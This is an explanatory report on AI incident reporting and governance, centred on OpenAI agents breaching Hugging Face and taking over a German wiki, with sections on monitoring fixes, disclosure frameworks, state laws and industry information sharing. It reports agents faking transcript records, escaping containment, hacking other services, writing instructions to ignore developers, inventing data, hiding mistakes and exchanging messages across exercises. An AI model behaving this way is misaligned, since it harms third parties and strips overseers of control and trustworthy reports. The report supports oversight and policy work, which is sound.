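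The agents had also interfered with the evidence. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts, or about 7 per cent, contained faked records of what an agent had done. The investigators found only fakes that were small, obvious experiments, but they could not rule out subtler ones. Many transcripts were too long for people to read, so the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, although Sol agents had taken part in the attack. The investigators acknowledge that Sol could have misled them without their noticing.

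The scope of METR and Redwood's review excluded the earlier events in training, the agents' later takeover of part of OpenAI's network, and how the behaviour had arisen. They also did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, investigation or planned corrections. As a result, nobody outside the company was examining why the late-May sighting went no further or why the run continued after 27 June. In its own report, OpenAI concentrated on technical lessons and said it was still reviewing its response to the early signs.

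A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* calls the investigation's terms extremely restrictive. The reader wants investigators to have the same access and editorial independence as the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US air crashes, and suggests requiring this by law if companies will not agree. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they worried about discouraging other developers from inviting investigators, and that this influenced some drafting and editing decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

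The criticism is weakest on the agents' behaviour, because OpenAI planned a two-day visit but then invited the investigators back twice and gave them a much fuller set of transcripts. It is much stronger on the company's own decisions. METR had itself proposed a broader inquiry in July. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, outsiders should also ask whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's corrections would remove the cause. METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months.

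### What OpenAI corrected

The most important gap was in monitoring, because OpenAI already had software that checked its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble but did not run it on these evaluations. Many workloads also shared one set of credentials for the store. OpenAI says the behaviour did not fit neatly into its categories of safety and security incidents. Security staff treated the problem as a compromised server, but a specialist in model behaviour might have recognised that the agents were likely to try again.

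OpenAI now requires this monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in an evaluation or in reward-based training. The most serious alerts page staff at any hour. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This pause rule is probably the most valuable correction, because it makes pausing the default when an alert is unresolved. In June, the on-call staff needed a reason to stop the run.

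Half an hour is still a long time, because the agents posted an average of about 550 messages and files an hour during the incident. OpenAI is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody answers a page, and on tools that would let responders halt every run of a given kind across the company.

OpenAI claims that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. Replaying an incident is a good way to check a correction, but the company had also used what it learned from its investigation to make its monitors better at catching this behaviour. If the current monitors include those improvements, catching the old incident is weak evidence that they would catch a different one.

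Other corrections were less advanced. OpenAI promised rules on which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must respond, who may stop a run and who may approve a restart, but in August it gave no dates for completing them. It did make a real sacrifice by keeping its largest planned training run on hold while it checked the new safeguards.

### OpenAI's disclosure framework and first six reports

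Outside researchers found OpenAI's next incident. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers led by the Nightingale Collective discovered roughly 17,000 posts on the German wiki, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leaders had known about the incident for weeks and kept it hidden while they dealt with Hugging Face.

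OpenAI published its framework on 16 September. Fried and Sabin (2026) explain in *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents* that the company's safety and alignment teams assign each case an employee flags to one of three tracks.

| Track | When OpenAI publishes |
|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Within 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | Within 12 business days |
| Larger investigation, generally for complex cases involving third parties | No fixed limit |

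OpenAI may issue a first notice before an investigation ends, but security or legal duties can delay the details. Employees who think the company should disclose a case can appeal to senior leadership if they are overruled.

The first six reports covered these cases:

- An unreleased model related to Astra wrote instructions into its own working summaries, including directions to ignore developer messages. OpenAI found 27 such summaries.
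- During training, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to conceal mistakes and invent missing historical data.
- A model searched public code for other people's access keys. When it could not get the earnings data it wanted, it made some up.
- Models uploaded files to public hosting services in October 2025 and January 2026 without asking the user.
- Agents in separate training exercises exchanged requests and answers through Artifactory.
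- Agents with instructions to use only local files put a workbook on the public internet so that others in the group could fetch it. The Indian Express dates this to April 2026.

The reports give other developers specific behaviour to look for in their own records.

The main objection is that OpenAI alone decides what qualifies. It chooses the track for each case, and its own leaders hear the appeals. Cases involving third parties go on the track without a deadline, although third parties have the most urgent need to know. The Hugging Face breach would almost certainly have gone on that track, and the wiki case probably would have too.

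OpenAI answers that no industry-wide standard exists and that it wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers, researchers and regulators. It can fairly delay technical details until the flaw is fixed, but that rarely justifies hiding that an event happened. OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face breach a day after discovering it, and left the details for later. Letting an outside reviewer read the cases OpenAI decides not to publish would answer much of the objection.

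### The ten federal practices

NIST, the NSA and CISA published their ten voluntary practices a month after OpenAI's framework. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or test agents on long tasks with little human supervision. ExecutiveGov notes that members of a NIST consortium group on agent monitoring and containment gave feedback. The table summarises the practices, based on the account in National Law Review.

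| Stage | Practices | What the organisation should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls; 2. Readiness of staff | Assess the risks before a run; give agents as little access as possible and expect them to find mistakes in the setup; agree a severity scale; hold drills; give outsiders a way to report problems; use independent auditors |
| Detect | 3. Watch for unexpected activity; 4. Protect the monitors | Define each agent's limits; monitor the model, its software, the computers and the network; keep agents away from the logs; attack the monitors to test them |
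| Respond | 5. Preserve and analyse evidence; 6. Shut down the activity | Save model versions and time-stamped logs, including actions that controls refused; have people verify key facts; stop affected runs automatically and pause similar agents; cancel exposed credentials |
| Recover | 7. Verify containment before restarting | Rebuild from trusted copies; test the monitors and the shutdown; replay the incident against the new controls; record the remaining risk that the organisation accepts; write a report on the lessons |
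| Report | 8. Tell affected parties; 9. Tell government; 10. Tell the public | Notify everyone whose systems the agent used, even on the way to another target; give their responders timelines and transcripts; meet legal duties, then consider a voluntary report |

Several of these practices would have helped OpenAI. Pausing similar agents would have changed the 27 June decision. Testing containment before a restart might have prevented the second escape. Under practice 5, investigators should also cross-check their findings with models outside the family that caused the incident. This would have reduced METR and Redwood's dependence on Sol.

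Recovery needs special care when an incident happens during training. A developer that only penalises a model when a monitor catches it cheating may teach it to cheat less visibly. The agencies therefore want developers to recover without reinforcing the original behaviour or making later misconduct harder to detect, but neither they nor anyone else has a tested method for doing so.

The practices also create work for lawyers. Saving every transcript may conflict with a company's rules on privacy and data retention. The lawyers writing in National Law Review advise companies to have a lawyer direct investigations where appropriate, so that a court is less likely to make them hand over the results. OpenAI's outside lawyers hired the experts who helped it after the breach, including CrowdStrike. With this arrangement, engineers may never see the findings they need. A company can reduce that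 risk by separating the factual timeline from the legal advice and sharing it widely. The National Law Review lawyers also expect the voluntary practices to become a benchmark for judging whether a developer acted reasonably, so a company that does not follow them should at least record why.

NIST also plans to revise SP 800-61, its general guide to handling cybersecurity incidents. According to Nelson, the guide dates back to 2004 and was last revised in 2025. MeriTalk reports that NIST is considering a Part A on cybersecurity incidents involving AI, alongside the possible Part B on misuse and malfunction. NIST may also update its guidance on keeping logs, and it plans a standing group where organisations can exchange lessons. It has set no deadlines for this work.

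Participants in NIST's May workshop said the revision is necessary because agents may fail faster than people can respond, and because the prompts and outputs that investigators need may contain sensitive information. Japan's AI Safety Institute has reached a similar conclusion about guides such as SP 800-61. It warns that an organisation that cannot observe why a system acted may not know how far an incident has spread, and may have to suspend far more than necessary. Good records can therefore limit how much an organisation has to shut down, as well as help it investigate.

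### Three delays

A company's response time can refer to at least three delays: the time before it detects an event, before it tells those affected, and before it tells the public. Better monitoring shortens the first. The other two depend mostly on who has the authority to send a notice and whether they need anyone's permission.

Detection took the most time in the Hugging Face breach. Agents first extracted secrets from Hugging Face's systems on 11 July, and OpenAI's alert came eight days later. OpenAI told Hugging Face the next day and the public the day after that. But an OpenAI team had seen agents on the internet in late May, almost eight weeks before the alert that stopped the tests, so counting from 11 July leaves out an earlier failure. The owners of other services may have waited longer than Hugging Face to be told, because OpenAI was still notifying some of them on 28 July.

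Detection also took most of the time in the Philadelphia case. Anthropic's model sent the false tip to police on 18 July. Anthropic found it in late September, 65 to 74 days later, and disclosed the case in October. No detective had seen the tip, so Anthropic had to find the incident in its own records.

The incident involving the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, spans 84 days, from 18 June to 10 September. It is hard for the developer to tell what to fix without knowing how much of that time each stage of the response took. The developer needs better monitoring if 80 of the days passed before anyone noticed, but more monitoring would achieve very little if someone noticed after four days and spent the rest deciding whom to tell.

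An incident record should therefore contain separate dates for the event, its detection, the notice to each affected party and publication. Publication deadlines, such as OpenAI's 6 and 12 business days, cannot start until somebody notices the event. If Anthropic had worked to the same deadlines, the false tip would still have gone unnoticed for at least 65 days.

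## Reporting incidents to governments and the public

Legal deadlines, like OpenAI's voluntary ones, start only when someone at the company learns of the incident, so a developer with poor monitoring can obey the law and report almost nothing. A legal duty adds a recipient outside the company and a penalty for not reporting. California and the European Union already impose this duty on frontier developers, and New York and Illinois will from January 2027. So far, the public has learned very little through these laws. GovAI points out that people learned about the recent cases from independent researchers, government testers, companies that agents had broken into, and the developers' own announcements.

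### Who must report, and how fast

California's law was the model for the other two states. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires frontier developers, defined as companies that have trained or started to train a model using more than 10^26 calculations, to report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). This narrow category covers mostly deaths, injuries and catastrophic losses.

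New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. On 27 March 2026 she signed amendments that align it with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* keeps a much shorter deadline for reporting incidents than California's law. The Illinois House passed SB 315 by 110 votes to none, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. The governor signed it on 6 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois Governor signed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)*. The Illinois law closely follows the other two but also requires independent external audits, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains.

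The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". Companies that sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice agree to file a first report within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm. Companies that sell high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, will have a separate reporting duty once the postponed rules for those systems apply.

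| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 | August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
| Who must report | Developers of models above 10^26 calculations | Same | Same | Developers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 calculations |
| To whom | Cal OES | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency agency and the Attorney General | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
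| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination or a reasonable belief | 72 hours from a reasonable belief | 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | Same | Same | No separate limit |
| Content of the first report | Date, why the event qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use | Same | Date, why the event qualifies and a short description; the official form also covers internal use | Dates, harm, victims, chain of events, the model and the company's response |
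| Publication | Anonymised yearly summary from 2027 | Anonymised yearly summary from 2028 | Anonymised yearly summary, the first by 1 January 2029 | No duty to publish individual reports |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

These rules can give one event several deadlines. Suppose an agent on sale in all four places interferes with a factory's controls and a worker is seriously injured. On 1 March 2027 the developer's staff learn enough to believe that they lost control of the model, and on 11 March they confirm it. The developer must report to New York and Illinois by 4 March, and under the European code by 16 March. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) interprets California's law as requiring a report only once an incident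 has definitely taken place, so that report would be due on 26 March. On this interpretation, a slow investigation would postpone the California deadline but not the New York one.

A four-sentence incident report could satisfy any of the three states' requirements. The developer doesn't have to explain the cause or promise a correction. The European code requires much more, including a root-cause analysis, updates at least every four weeks while the incident continues, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. All three states also require large developers to submit summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless they arrange another schedule. These summaries could be more informative than the incident reports, since most of the 2026 cases happened inside companies before release.

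Every frontier developer must report incidents, but the states can fine only large ones, with annual revenue above $500 million, for failing to do so. A start-up that trains an enormous model with investors' money but has few customers could break the law without risking that fine. The state fines are also small. For a company with revenue of $20 billion a year, California's maximum of $1 million is about 26 minutes of revenue, while the European maximum is $600 million.

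The state laws do little for victims or the public. None of them requires a developer to tell the organisation whose systems an agent entered. All three exempt individual reports from public-records requests, so the public gets only an anonymised summary. An incident in Illinois in January 2027 might not appear in a summary for almost two years. Incident reports can help people prevent a repeat, discover new risks, test whether safeguards work and estimate insurance losses, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). An annual count would do little for these purposes unless the agency also describes what went wrong. That may be hard to do anonymously because so few companies train frontier models.

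### What the laws have produced so far

California's SB 53 has been in force for almost a year, and its first serious test was the Hugging Face breach. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold". A Cal OES spokesperson added that the law was never meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident. It is reasonable to exclude an ordinary stolen password, but most people would expect an AI safety law to cover hundreds of agents attacking another company.

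Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53. This is difficult to check because the reports are confidential, and outsiders cannot tell whether a year without reports was also a year without incidents. No regulator appears to have published a summary of the reports. Cal OES's *Reports to the Legislature* page listed no such summary in late August 2026, and the first is not due until 2027.

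Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the breach. Wiener was running for Congress when he said this and had an obvious interest in being right. SB 1047's annual outside audits might have helped more than its reporting rules. OpenAI announced its part in the breach a day after discovering it, so a wider reporting duty would have changed little about the final notice. But no one outside the company could ask what had happened after staff saw agents on the internet in late May.

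OpenAI opposed SB 1047 but now wants California to strengthen SB 53. Newsom's office says the state designed SB 53 to be updated. The law provides for a yearly review, first due by 1 January 2027, but only of which models and developers it applies to. Changing what counts as a critical safety incident would take a new act. New York's office will have somewhat more freedom because it can consider additional reporting requirements by regulation, including information about what a company did after an incident.

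Members of the public can also report incidents, through a confidential portal linked from Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page. This matters because outsiders discovered several of the 2026 incidents. However, Cal OES must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review the public's. The form must also explain why the event qualifies, and a person who finds agents on an abandoned wiki, for example, cannot know whether a model deceived its developer. When CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, surveyed the field in 2024, it found only two organisations actively collecting incident reports from citizens.

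### The federal process

In October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed the visa applications and the false police tip, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and remedy any harm. At its first formal meeting a few days later, the task force assigned Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, to work out how AI companies should report breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials, Hoefer reports. NIST and its partner agencies published their voluntary practices the next day.

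A demand to report "immediately" is hard to enforce, even though it sounds stricter than 72 hours. Congress has passed no law specifically requiring developers to report AI incidents, so the demand carries no statutory deadline or fine. Michael also has to decide which events count. If he uses the agencies' definition of a control incident, companies would report agents that break their limits even when they harm no one. A definition based on hacks and breaches would exclude the visa forms. The choice of department may also affect how frankly developers report, because the Pentagon buys AI and a developer might worry about losing a contract.

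A voluntary federal channel could still gain legal force through the states. Each of the three state laws lets officials designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least roughly as strict as the state's. A developer that then chooses to follow the federal standard instead violates state law if it breaks that standard. New York also requires developers to send it copies of their federal reports at the same time as they send them to the federal authorities. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* adds the condition that the federal rules must require independent audits. The October practices are unlikely to qualify in Illinois, since they recommend independent auditors but do not require them.

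Members of Congress introduced two relevant bills on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting (FRONTIER) Act. *Congress moves at tech pace* describes it as the core of a 269-page discussion draft from seven weeks earlier. The FRONTIER Act combines incident reporting with risk-management rules, independent audits and continuing assessments, according to Buie-Moltz in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance*. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of certain powerful systems to keep the ability to slow or shut them down, and let federal officials intervene in an emergency. Both bills will lapse in January unless Congress passes them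 first.

### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI published its proposals in September 2026, before the White House made its demand. The table pairs each recommendation with a gap in the current rules.

| Recommendation | Gap |
|---|---|
| Extend compulsory reporting to near misses | California's threshold excluded the Hugging Face breach, so it would also have excluded the warnings before it |
| Include incidents during training, evaluation and internal use | Most of the 2026 incidents happened before release, and it is unclear how far EU law covers that stage |
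| Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses | OpenAI invited its own investigators and agreed limits on what they examined |
| Make it easier to establish whose agent did something | Hugging Face announced the break-in without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| Specify which data developers must preserve | The state laws contain no list of logs to keep after an incident |
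| Pilot safe harbours for early, candid reports | A company that reports honestly has little protection if somebody uses the report against it |
| Require plans to fix failures, check that companies carry them out, and share the lessons | State reports need no remedy, and EU rules do not require developers to share lessons routinely |

Independent investigation would probably make the most difference, because a developer is badly placed to judge whether its own managers ignored a warning. The recommendation depends on what "sufficiently serious" means, and the agency that receives the report should decide that. A company that decided for itself could avoid an investigation by giving the incident a lower rating.

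Better attribution would have saved time in July, when OpenAI identified its agents four days after Hugging Face announced the intrusion. But this is the hardest recommendation to carry out. An agent could carry a label naming its developer, but an agent that is already ignoring its limits may drop the label. A register of the network addresses that developers use for testing would be harder to evade, though OpenAI's agents had relayed some of their traffic through an outside account.

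A duty to preserve logs and submit a correction plan would be much easier to add to the existing laws. A duty to report near misses would have to cover only a few observable events, or companies could flood an agency with trivial cases.

### Whether compulsory reporting makes companies less candid

Timothy Laseter, a professor at the University of Virginia's business school, wants policy to maximise rapid disclosure. As Buie-Moltz reports, he fears that companies will hide weaknesses if reporting them automatically leads to punishment or shutdowns. The argument against compulsory reporting goes roughly like this:

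1. A candid report is evidence that somebody can use against the company.
2. Companies try to reduce that risk.
3. A company that has to report incidents will therefore investigate less, or write less down.

A report can become evidence. Hoefer observes that an account of what failed, and what engineers knew at the time, is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. Confidential filing keeps a report from journalists and competitors, but not from officials. Illinois sends the report directly to the Attorney General, the only official who can sue for a penalty under the act. New York's office must consider passing reports to the state's attorney general.

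Engineers' messages, test logs and the internal investigation would usually be far more damaging in court than the short report that a state requires, and a judge can order a company to produce many of them whether or not it had to file a report. Abolishing the duty to report would therefore remove only a small part of the legal risk.

There is good evidence that companies write less about incidents because they fear being sued. Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods (2023) interviewed more than 60 people who handle cybersecurity incidents. They found that lawyers often told investigators not to recommend improvements, and sometimes not to write a final report at all, in case what they wrote came up in court. Many of these incidents also involved a legal duty to notify people, so the study cannot separate the effect of that duty from the effect of fearing a lawsuit.

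Chris Parker, a colleague of Laseter's, compares AI incidents with product recalls, which combine voluntary action with consequences for companies that fail to act. A General Motors recall shows why the consequences matter. US carmakers must report a safety defect within five working days, but staff at General Motors knew about problems with an ignition switch for about a decade before the company recalled the cars in 2014. The fault led to at least 124 deaths. A 2008 company presentation had advised employees not to write words such as "defect", "dangerous" or "Challenger". General Motors paid $35 million for reporting late, then the largest civil penalty the regulator could impose.

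Disclosing errors does not always increase legal costs. In 2001 the University of Michigan's hospitals began telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation where the hospital was at fault. Allen Kachalia and colleagues (2010) found that lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75 a month per 100,000 patient encounters. The study covered only one hospital system, and malpractice claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan, so the policy may explain only part of the change.

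The cases of 2026 also show that companies keep quiet when they have no duty to report. OpenAI knew that its agents had taken over the German wiki and chose not to disclose it. CNA reports that the company acknowledged some other incidents only after third parties had made them public, including an intrusion into RubyGems, a public repository of software packages. It is unclear whether OpenAI already knew about that intrusion. If it did, voluntary disclosure failed again. Otherwise the problem was detection, which a reporting deadline would not have fixed. Fear of lawsuits may explain some of this silence, but that fear also exists under a voluntary system.

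The effect of a duty to report therefore depends heavily on the penalty for concealment. Suppose a company expects a candid report to add $20 million to its legal costs. California's maximum fine of $1 million would not make concealment more expensive than reporting, even if the company were certain to pay it. A fine of $600 million would, if the company thought its chance of paying was greater than 1 in 30. Executives can also face criminal charges, and the risk of prison probably deters them more than a fine the company can afford. In 2022 a jury convicted Joe Sullivan, Uber's former security chief, of obstructing a federal investigation by concealing a data breach.

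Higher penalties work better alongside a safe harbour, a legal promise that nobody will use a candid report against the reporter in specified ways. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes this combination, with protection from liability for taking part and sanctions for negligent or deliberate misreporting. Congress wrote something similar for critical infrastructure in a 2022 law on cyber incident reporting. Under that law, courts cannot admit as evidence the required reports or documents that a company created solely to prepare them, but the underlying facts remain available to a court.

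An AI safe harbour should protect the incident report but not the facts in it. Otherwise, a company could put its most damaging information into a protected report and withhold it from a victim's lawyers. Courts should still be able to obtain the logs, and a company that files late or leaves out a known victim should lose the protection. A business that an agent has broken into could still sue for its losses.

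The choice of recipient also matters, because a company may speak more freely to an agency that cannot punish it. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* compares nine safety-critical industries and treats the difference between regulators and agencies without regulatory powers as one of the main design questions. It also considers voluntary channels alongside compulsory thresholds. California could keep Cal OES as the recipient and restrict when it passes a report to the Attorney General, but Illinois would have to change its law.

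The argument about candour is therefore right about how companies behave, but it is a reason to protect reports better rather than to let companies choose whether to report.

### The dispute over short deadlines

The 72-hour limit was one of the most contentious points in New York's negotiations, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* (2025). Hochul had proposed California's 15 days, and legislators restored the shorter limit. FMF, the industry body, argues that a deadline can be too short for thorough analysis. In the first three days of an incident, the people who understand it best are usually trying to stop it, and if they also have to report to three or four authorities, they may do both jobs badly.

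The Hugging Face breach shows how an early report can be wrong. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on 20 July, so a 72-hour report would have been due on 23 July. That report might have said that all work with the models involved had been shut down, as staff believed by then, but they found and stopped another version on 29 July. A report under a 15-day limit, due on 4 August, could have avoided this mistake.

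Neither limit allows time for a full explanation. OpenAI and its outside investigators took until late August to publish theirs, so even 15 days would be too short if a report had to wait for thorough analysis. The practical solution is to separate the first notice from the final account, as the European code does. All three states let developers amend a report later. Their bans on misleading statements also exempt statements that were reasonable at the time and made in good faith, so an honest mistake on the third day should not lead to a fine.

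Short deadlines cause more trouble when it is hard to tell whether an event qualifies. A death is usually obvious, but deciding whether a model's deception "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk" may take weeks of testing. Throughout that time, a cautious lawyer could argue that nobody yet has a reasonable belief that the event qualifies. Regulators could reduce this problem by publishing examples of deception that companies should report before they finish the analysis.

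An early report can be useful even if parts of it are wrong. OpenAI was still notifying some of the other affected services on 28 July. An agency that had received an imperfect report on 23 July could have warned those services five days earlier to check their accounts.

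## Sharing safety information between companies

A developer that finds a flaw can also warn other developers directly, without waiting for an agency to read a report. The warning is likely to be useful because the companies build their models in similar ways, run them on much of the same public software and sometimes hire the same firms to test them. Matias and Zhang (2026) point out in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that after OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face breach, other developers quickly found similar incidents of their own that nobody had noticed or disclosed. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* names Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI among those that reported such cases months late. In late May, an OpenAI team had seen agents reach the internet. If OpenAI had warned its rivals then, they could have started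 searching almost eight weeks earlier.

Sharing safety information is difficult because the company giving the warning bears most of the burden, while its competitors get the benefit. Its engineers have to work out what happened, its lawyers worry about who else will read the account, and its competitors learn that it made a mistake. OpenAI accepts the argument for sharing. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* quotes its view that published examples may help identify problems "other AI developers might encounter". But in the same month, Reuters revealed that OpenAI had stayed silent about the German wiki.

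### What a delay costs

Suppose five developers have the same flaw in their test software, and one of them finds it. Each of the other four will run into the flaw at random, after 60 days on average, and have an incident, unless somebody tells it about the flaw first, in which case it fixes the flaw immediately. If nobody has told the four by day *t*, the chance that each has had an incident is 1 − e^(−*t*/60), so the average number of incidents among them is 4 × (1 − e^(−*t*/60)).

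| The first finder shares on | Incidents if the others fix it at once | Incidents if the fix takes 20 days |
|---|---|---|
| Day 8 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Day 30 | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| Day 90 | 3.1 | 3.4 |

Warning other companies on day 8 instead of day 90 prevents about 2.6 incidents, all at those companies. The developer that found the flaw gains nothing from sharing it, but may benefit when another developer finds the next one. If five developers each find one such flaw first, each gives one warning and receives four, which together spare it about 2.6 incidents. Joining the exchange is worthwhile if giving a candid warning would harm a developer less than those incidents would. A developer that received warnings but never gave any would do even better, so rivals need an agreement that requires everyone to contribute.

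The example depends on several assumptions. The last column shows that a 20-day repair removes much of the advantage of an early warning. If only half of the other developers have the flaw, all the figures halve. Two developers that use the same testing firm may have their incidents on the same day, which makes bad months worse but leaves the average unchanged.

The assumption that companies encounter a flaw at random does not hold when someone is looking for it. A person who finds a way around one model's safeguards will usually try it on others the same day. If this cut the average time before an incident at each company from 60 days to 5, the other four companies would have 3.2 incidents between them by day 8, and a warning would have to go out within about a day to help much. Sharing information can also lead to deliberate misuse, because any recipient could leak the details.

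### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) has six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six signed an agreement in March 2025 to share safety information with one another. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, its staff had spent the previous year working out the scope and the legal protections with the members' experts and lawyers. The agreement is voluntary and covers three categories:

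- vulnerabilities, meaning flaws that could make a model unsafe or insecure, such as a way around its safeguards or tampered training data;
- threats, meaning the people who try to steal or manipulate models, and their methods;
- capabilities of concern, meaning abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to develop weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) may use information shared under its agreement only for safety and security. FMF lists nine permitted uses, including evaluations, safeguards, incident response plans and safety research. A company can use a rival's collection of jailbreaks to train its own model to resist them, but not to make the model better at writing advertisements. The forum leaves more general AI problems to other channels, so the agreement wouldn't cover a biased hiring tool. It also doesn't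 cover commercial plans or companies outside the forum.

FMF keeps the scope narrow so that the information reaches the people who can act on it. This makes sense for jailbreaks, but the incidents of 2026 don't fit the categories well. Nobody had attacked Anthropic's models when they entered other organisations' systems. The models' behaviour could count as a capability of concern, since that category includes autonomy. But the lesson other developers most needed was that a contractor's test machines may be online when everyone thinks they are offline, and the staff who learn this may not think to share it with the forum.

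The public evidence that members use the agreement comes mostly from the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) itself. Its *Progress Update*, published in February 2026, reports that members have shared information in all three categories, including collections of jailbreaks, and that this supported their efforts to improve security. The forum has also used the material to prepare guidance and test questions on requests that could serve either legitimate or harmful work in biology and cybersecurity. By May, FMF was claiming "concrete safety and security improvements" across its members. It has not published how many warnings members sent, how quickly they sent them, whether all six contributed, or any example of an incident that a warning prevented. Some of this has to stay secret, but FMF could publish the number of warnings without helping an attacker.

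According to *Frontier Model Forum*, a commercial post about business risk, Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the forum to share signs that Chinese companies were training models on outputs from the three companies' models. This is the most specific use of the forum to have become public. If the report is right, it fits the incentives in the worked example. A company whose model is copied is a victim with little to be embarrassed about, and it gains directly if its rivals help stop the copying. That makes copying much easier to report than a break-in at another company by its own agent.

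The agreement does not appear to have changed after the July breach. As of 10 September, the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page listed nothing on information sharing later than May, and the forum has announced no change since. In February, it had already planned to try sharing information with non-member companies, starting with other frontier developers. It is not public whether OpenAI used the agreement to warn the other five about its agents.

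OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google, which are also members of the forum. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) says it is modelled on the organisation through which US brokers regulate themselves. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the companies hope to open it by early 2027, without government oversight. Such a body could require its members to share warnings, which the forum's voluntary agreement cannot do. In November, ten AI companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral also promised early warnings in the "Paris call for AI safety and security". BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that Google and Meta have not signed and that nobody has explained how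 the promises will be enforced.

### Public databases and sharing centres

Other channels accept information from more people, but they differ in who can read it and in whether anyone checks it.

| Channel | Who submits | Who reads | What somebody verifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Anyone, usually with a link to a news report | Everyone | Editors check that the case fits their rules, but do not investigate it |
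| OECD incident monitor | Nobody: software collects news reports | Everyone | Very little beyond automatic sorting |
| MITRE's AI Incident Sharing | Organisations and individuals who know of an incident | A vetted group, after MITRE removes names | MITRE screens reports, but does not promise to investigate |
| CISA's AI collaboration playbook | Companies, voluntarily | CISA and partners, within limits the sender sets | CISA's analysts assess reports and may combine them with others |
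| Proposed US AI information-sharing centre | Probably AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure | The same groups and federal agencies | Undecided |
| FMF agreement | Six members | The same six | Recipients can test a flaw on their own models |

The first two channels are best for studying how AI goes wrong in public. Editors of the AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026). The OECD's count reached 435 in one month at the start of 2026 and averaged more than 300 a month. At that rate, the OECD would count about ten times as many incidents in a year as the database did in 2025, although both draw on the news. Most of the gap must come from differences in how they count incidents, so neither figure shows how often AI causes harm. The rise since 2024 could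 reflect more incidents, more journalists looking for them, or both.

A database of news reports also can't include anything the press hasn't found. It would not have included OpenAI's late-May sighting, and it would have included the German wiki only in September. Its entries rarely contain the logs and settings an engineer would need to check for the same fault. Help Net Security points out that AI failures are hard to reproduce even inside a company, because a model's output can vary with the wording of a request and what came before it.

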